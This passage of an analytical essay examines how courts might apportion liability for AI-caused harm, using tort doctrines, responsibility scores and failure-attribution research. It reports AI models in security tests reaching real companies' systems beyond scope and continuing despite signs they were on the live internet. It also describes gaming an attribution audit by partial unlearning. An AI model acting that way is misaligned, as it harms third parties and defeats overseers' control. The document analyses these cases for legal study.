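In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. The rule applies only if both were careless towards the victim. Two of the three developers may have done nothing wrong, and they had no contact with the woman on that occasion.

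*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug prescribed to pregnant women that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. About 200 companies had made it, and after so many years a daughter often could not find out which one had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each had to pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it had not made the pills her mother took.

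Lior thinks market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry and their models are similar. She adds that the rule would encourage these companies to keep track of their products. She acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use it outside the DES cases, partly because it requires interchangeable products.

That objection is a strong one here. All the DES pills had the same formula, but one assistant may give unsafe schedules far more often than another. The chance that an assistant was the source depends on its share of the questions multiplied by its rate of unsafe answers, as these invented figures show:

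| Assistant | Share of such questions | Rate of unsafe schedules | Chance that it was the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2% | 17% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 42% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 42% |

Under the ordinary standard of proof, the woman loses against all three. Under market-share liability, A pays 60% of her damages, although it was probably not the source and is the safest of the three. Kim describes European model rules that would treat each activity as a cause in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the damage. These rules fit the case better, although A could still object that a 2% rate does not make it careless.

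The English rule from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) covers workers who developed mesothelioma after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Medical science could not identify whose fibres caused the disease, so the House of Lords ruled that every employer that had materially increased the risk was liable. *Sienkiewicz* extended this rule to Mrs Costello's single employer, which, as Luo and colleagues note, bore full responsibility. Each of those employers had exposed the worker to asbestos, but if the woman consulted only one assistant, the other two did not increase her risk. If she had consulted all three, her case would be closer to *Fairchild*, but English courts have largely limited the rule to asbestos disease.

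She may not need a special rule, because an answer carries more information about its source than a pill does. An expert with access to the models can compute how probable the printed text is under each one. Suppose the schedule is 300 tokens long, and C gives each token a probability of 0.50 and B gives each one 0.45. C is then (0.50/0.45)³⁰⁰, or about 50 trillion, times as likely as B to have produced that text. The calculation requires the original wording and a good idea of the context, so it would fail if she had only written down the doses.

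If fifty services run the same downloaded model, their copies are as interchangeable as DES pills, but the developer is known and only the service that produced the output is unidentified.

### Degree of responsibility

Computer scientists have tried to measure how responsible each cause is for a result. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an early version of the Halpern-Pearl definition of a cause and give each cause this score:

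degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

A cause's score is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the cause became decisive. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of her voters could have reversed the result, so *k* is 0 and each voter scores 1. If she wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each scores 1/6. Anything that was not a cause scores 0.

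In the earlier example, any twenty-five of the forty forum posts would have been enough to teach the model the pattern. Fifteen other posts would have to be removed before any one post became decisive, so each post scores 1/16. If the assistant and the woman's friend each gave advice that was enough to persuade her, each scores 1/2.

These scores cannot be used directly to divide damages, because they don't add up to 1. The forty posts' scores add up to 2.5. If the pharmacy's omission and the developer's lack of testing were both but-for causes, each scores 1, even if one was a small oversight and the other was reckless.

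Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew or ought to have known. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who it is. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a doctor whose drug kills a patient may have full responsibility but no blame if he could not have known of the side effect.

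*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research from the social sciences, reports that Chockler and Halpern's responsibility measure predicted people's judgements about members of a group better than a simple counterfactual model did. This makes it a reasonable guide to how jurors might think. But even their blame score does not measure legal fault. If a pharmacy should have expected its missing instruction to be decisive in one chat in 10,000, its degree of blame for any one chat is 0.0001. A court would ask whether a sentence that takes almost no effort to write was worth including, and would probably find the pharmacy careless. Chockler and Halpern also deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter in law.

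### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

Luo and colleagues designed a method whose shares of responsibility add up to 100%. They consider a worker who smoked, breathed asbestos and developed lung cancer. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, there are five possibilities: the cancer needed both exposures, it needed only smoking, it needed only asbestos, either exposure would have been enough, or it would have happened anyway. Their basic rule assigns all the responsibility to a single active cause, or splits it equally if both exposures were active.

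Nobody knows which possibility is true of a particular worker, so the method averages over them. The data do not even show how common each one is. But suppose we replace one worker whose cancer needed only smoking and one whose cancer needed only asbestos with one who needed both and one for whom either was enough. The disease rates stay the same, and so do the total shares, so the missing information does not affect the answer. If *r₁₁* is the rate with both exposures, *r₁₀* with smoking alone, *r₀₁* with asbestos alone and *r₀₀* with neither, then

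smoking's share = (*r₁₁* + *r₁₀* − *r₀₁* − *r₀₀*) / 2*r₁₁* = (4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) / 9.02 = 51.8%

Asbestos gets 45.6%, and the remaining 2.7% goes to background risk. The method also accepts other rules for splitting responsibility, and Luo and colleagues applied four of them to the same data:

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split between active causes | 51.8% | 45.6% | 2.7% |
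| More weight on background risk | 32.6% | 30.1% | 37.4% |
| More weight on smoking | 61.2–62.4% | 35.2–36.5% | 2.4% |
| More weight on the workplace | 40.2–41.4% | 56.2–57.4% | 2.4% |

So the asbestos company's share could be anything from 30% to 57%, depending on a choice that no medical study can settle. Luo and colleagues leave that choice to others, but suggest that a larger background share is closer to legal practice. This is doubtful for injuries, since courts generally don't reduce a careless defendant's liability because the victim was unusually vulnerable, so a customer's epilepsy would not reduce what a pharmacy owes.

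The leaflet and the holiday message show the problem even more clearly. On the invented rates used earlier for their Shapley values, the equal-split rule gives the leaflet 53%, the message 40% and the background 7%. With two causes, this is the same as dividing each Shapley value by the total rate of unsafe schedules. But mentioning a holiday was not careless, so the message's 40% should not reduce the woman's damages. The leaflet may have been accurate about its own medicine, in which case its 53% counts a good deal against the pharmacy that added it to the collection, but not against its publisher.

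Courts consider causation when they divide a loss. The American Law Institute advises them to weigh the strength of the causal connection and the nature of each party's conduct, including what the party knew about the risk. An expert's percentages can help a court assess the causal connection but not the conduct.

### When a score decides who gets paid

Some researchers and companies propose paying authors according to how much their work influenced a model's output. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) tested what would happen if an independent auditor calculated the payments with TRAK or a similar method called LoGra. They trained a very small language model on 20 old books and treated 15 as belonging to authors who had to be paid. For each point in a generated text, the auditor ranked the training examples and split the money equally among the top 1,000.

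At first the authors received 72 cents of every dollar. The researchers then trained the model further on the authors' books and made it partly unlearn the free ones. This cut the authors' pay by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra, even though the developer had used their work more. Their pay probably fell because well-learned examples have small gradients, which also made thoroughly learned facts hard to trace, and because unlearning makes the gradients of the free books larger. The change did not require tampering with the audit or knowing which method the auditor used.

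The model still wrote in the authors' styles, according to another language model. But its accuracy at predicting the next token in their books fell from 68% to 48%, so the developer did lose some performance. Further training without the unlearning reduced TRAK payments by only 9.1%. The experiment was also on a far smaller scale than any commercial model.

The weakness would matter just as much if courts used these scores to divide damages. A developer that wanted to blame a data supplier could, in principle, make its model partly unlearn the supplier's documents before release, which might raise the documents' scores while reducing their actual effect. Retraining the model without the documents would be much harder to manipulate this way, because it measures how the model's answers change.

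### Finding the agent at fault

Some services divide a task among several AI agents. In a pharmacy, one might search the leaflets, another calculate the doses and a third write the answer. If different firms supply the agents, finding out which agent made the mistake helps to identify the firm that should pay.

Researchers test this on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which people marked the agent at fault and the decisive error. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, so it is a but-for cause. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps took information from earlier ones, then follows mistakes through the map. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12, another overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the final answer at step 19 was wrong. The method correctly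 identified step 16 as the decisive error.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a method for tracing a failure to the agent and step responsible. The best version identified the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the exact step in 52.7%. The best of seven other methods using the same model reached 63.6% and 43.5%. Every method tested was markedly worse at identifying the step than the agent.

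Scores are higher on Who&When Pro. On a selection of its text runs, Deng and colleagues scored 85.4% for identifying the agent and 80.3% for identifying the step. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro's creators insert an error into a successful run and keep the run only if it then fails. This gives much better evidence of the true cause than asking someone to read a failed run. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls attribution "nearly saturated" on the single-agent runs.

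But inserting an error can leave traces that reveal where it is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one system, no reasoning appeared after the inserted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, which had to work out the answer, was right in 58.8% of runs. A high score on such runs does not prove that a method can trace an ordinary mistake.

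People don't always agree on the answer either. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measured agreement between human annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.91 on tasks averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on programming tasks averaging 120 steps.

These methods are therefore useful for choosing which steps to replay, but a court should not rely on them alone to decide which firm was at fault. They are also designed to find one decisive error, but several firms can be liable. If the agent that calculates doses makes a mistake and the agent that should check them misses it, correcting either error could have prevented the injury.

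### Several causes of the same incident

In the four incidents Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to target. The models ran without the security safeguards Anthropic normally ships, which is standard for such tests.

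Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet, so the open connection was a but-for cause. To investigate other possible causes, it replayed parts of the runs with changes. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when given stronger evidence that it was on the real internet, but telling it so unambiguously stopped it from completing its plan by the original route. The false instruction therefore probably mattered, although correcting it with weaker hints would not have been enough.

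A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next step, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. The replays do not establish that a clear limit in the original instructions would have prevented the incident, because the reminder's effect faded quickly and those instructions came hundreds of steps before some of the harmful actions.

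The model's recklessness also made a difference. In a simulation of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If those rates held in the real incident, the probability that a model as cautious as the newer ones would have avoided the harm is at least 50/80, or about 0.62. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation represents real conditions.

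A court cannot make the model pay a share of the damages, so the model's recklessness would count against the company that trained it, if that company was careless. The open connection would count against whoever should have checked it. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it put much more weight on the models' behaviour. That change could affect how a court divides the loss between Anthropic and its partner. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, is investigating the incidents independently, which is sensible because a possible defendant wrote the main account of the causes.

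### Can anyone separate the contributions?

Mukherjee and Chang think that courts will often be unable to make such divisions. They argue that modern AI agents behave randomly, change in response to their users and adapt to new tasks, which makes human and machine contributions impossible to separate. Logs do not solve the problem, they say, because they record inputs and outputs but not how the system adapted in between. They would hold developers and deployers of high-risk systems strictly liable regardless of where a harmful act originated, with some relief for firms that followed good safety practices. No-fault funds would cover common minor harms.

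One of their examples is a hiring agent that starts to discriminate against some applicants. The cause could be its training data, the employer's settings or its own adaptation, and they fear that the employer could escape liability. But they note that American discrimination law already holds employers liable for the effects of such tools, even if another company built them. A court can therefore hold the employer liable without separating the causes.

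Kim takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that humans still control AI but that this control is spread among the many people who choose its data, design, training and use. Several causes also contribute when a brick falls on a pedestrian, including gravity, a flaw in the building and the pedestrian's choice of route, but nobody concludes that the brick acted by itself. Kim thinks courts should first try their existing rules for multiple and uncertain causes, provided firms document their work and give claimants access to the records.

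For injuries, Kim has the better argument. In a negligence case, the court must decide whether a particular careless act made a difference, and it can do this without dividing an answer into human and machine parts. Reruns can often show whether the act made a difference, even when its effect depends on everything else in the context. Interacting causes have no single correct set of percentages, but courts have managed to divide losses by fault when smoking and asbestos interacted in the same way.

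Mukherjee and Chang's argument is more convincing for an agent that has worked with one person for months and whose earlier states nobody saved. Kim's point that the same inputs produce the same output doesn't help much when the inputs are gone. But even Mukherjee and Chang suggest that causal models and Shapley values could estimate the human and machine contributions well enough to give courts useful statistical evidence. Courts would still have to divide responsibility under strict liability, because if the developer and the pharmacy both had to pay regardless of fault, they would argue about how much each owed.
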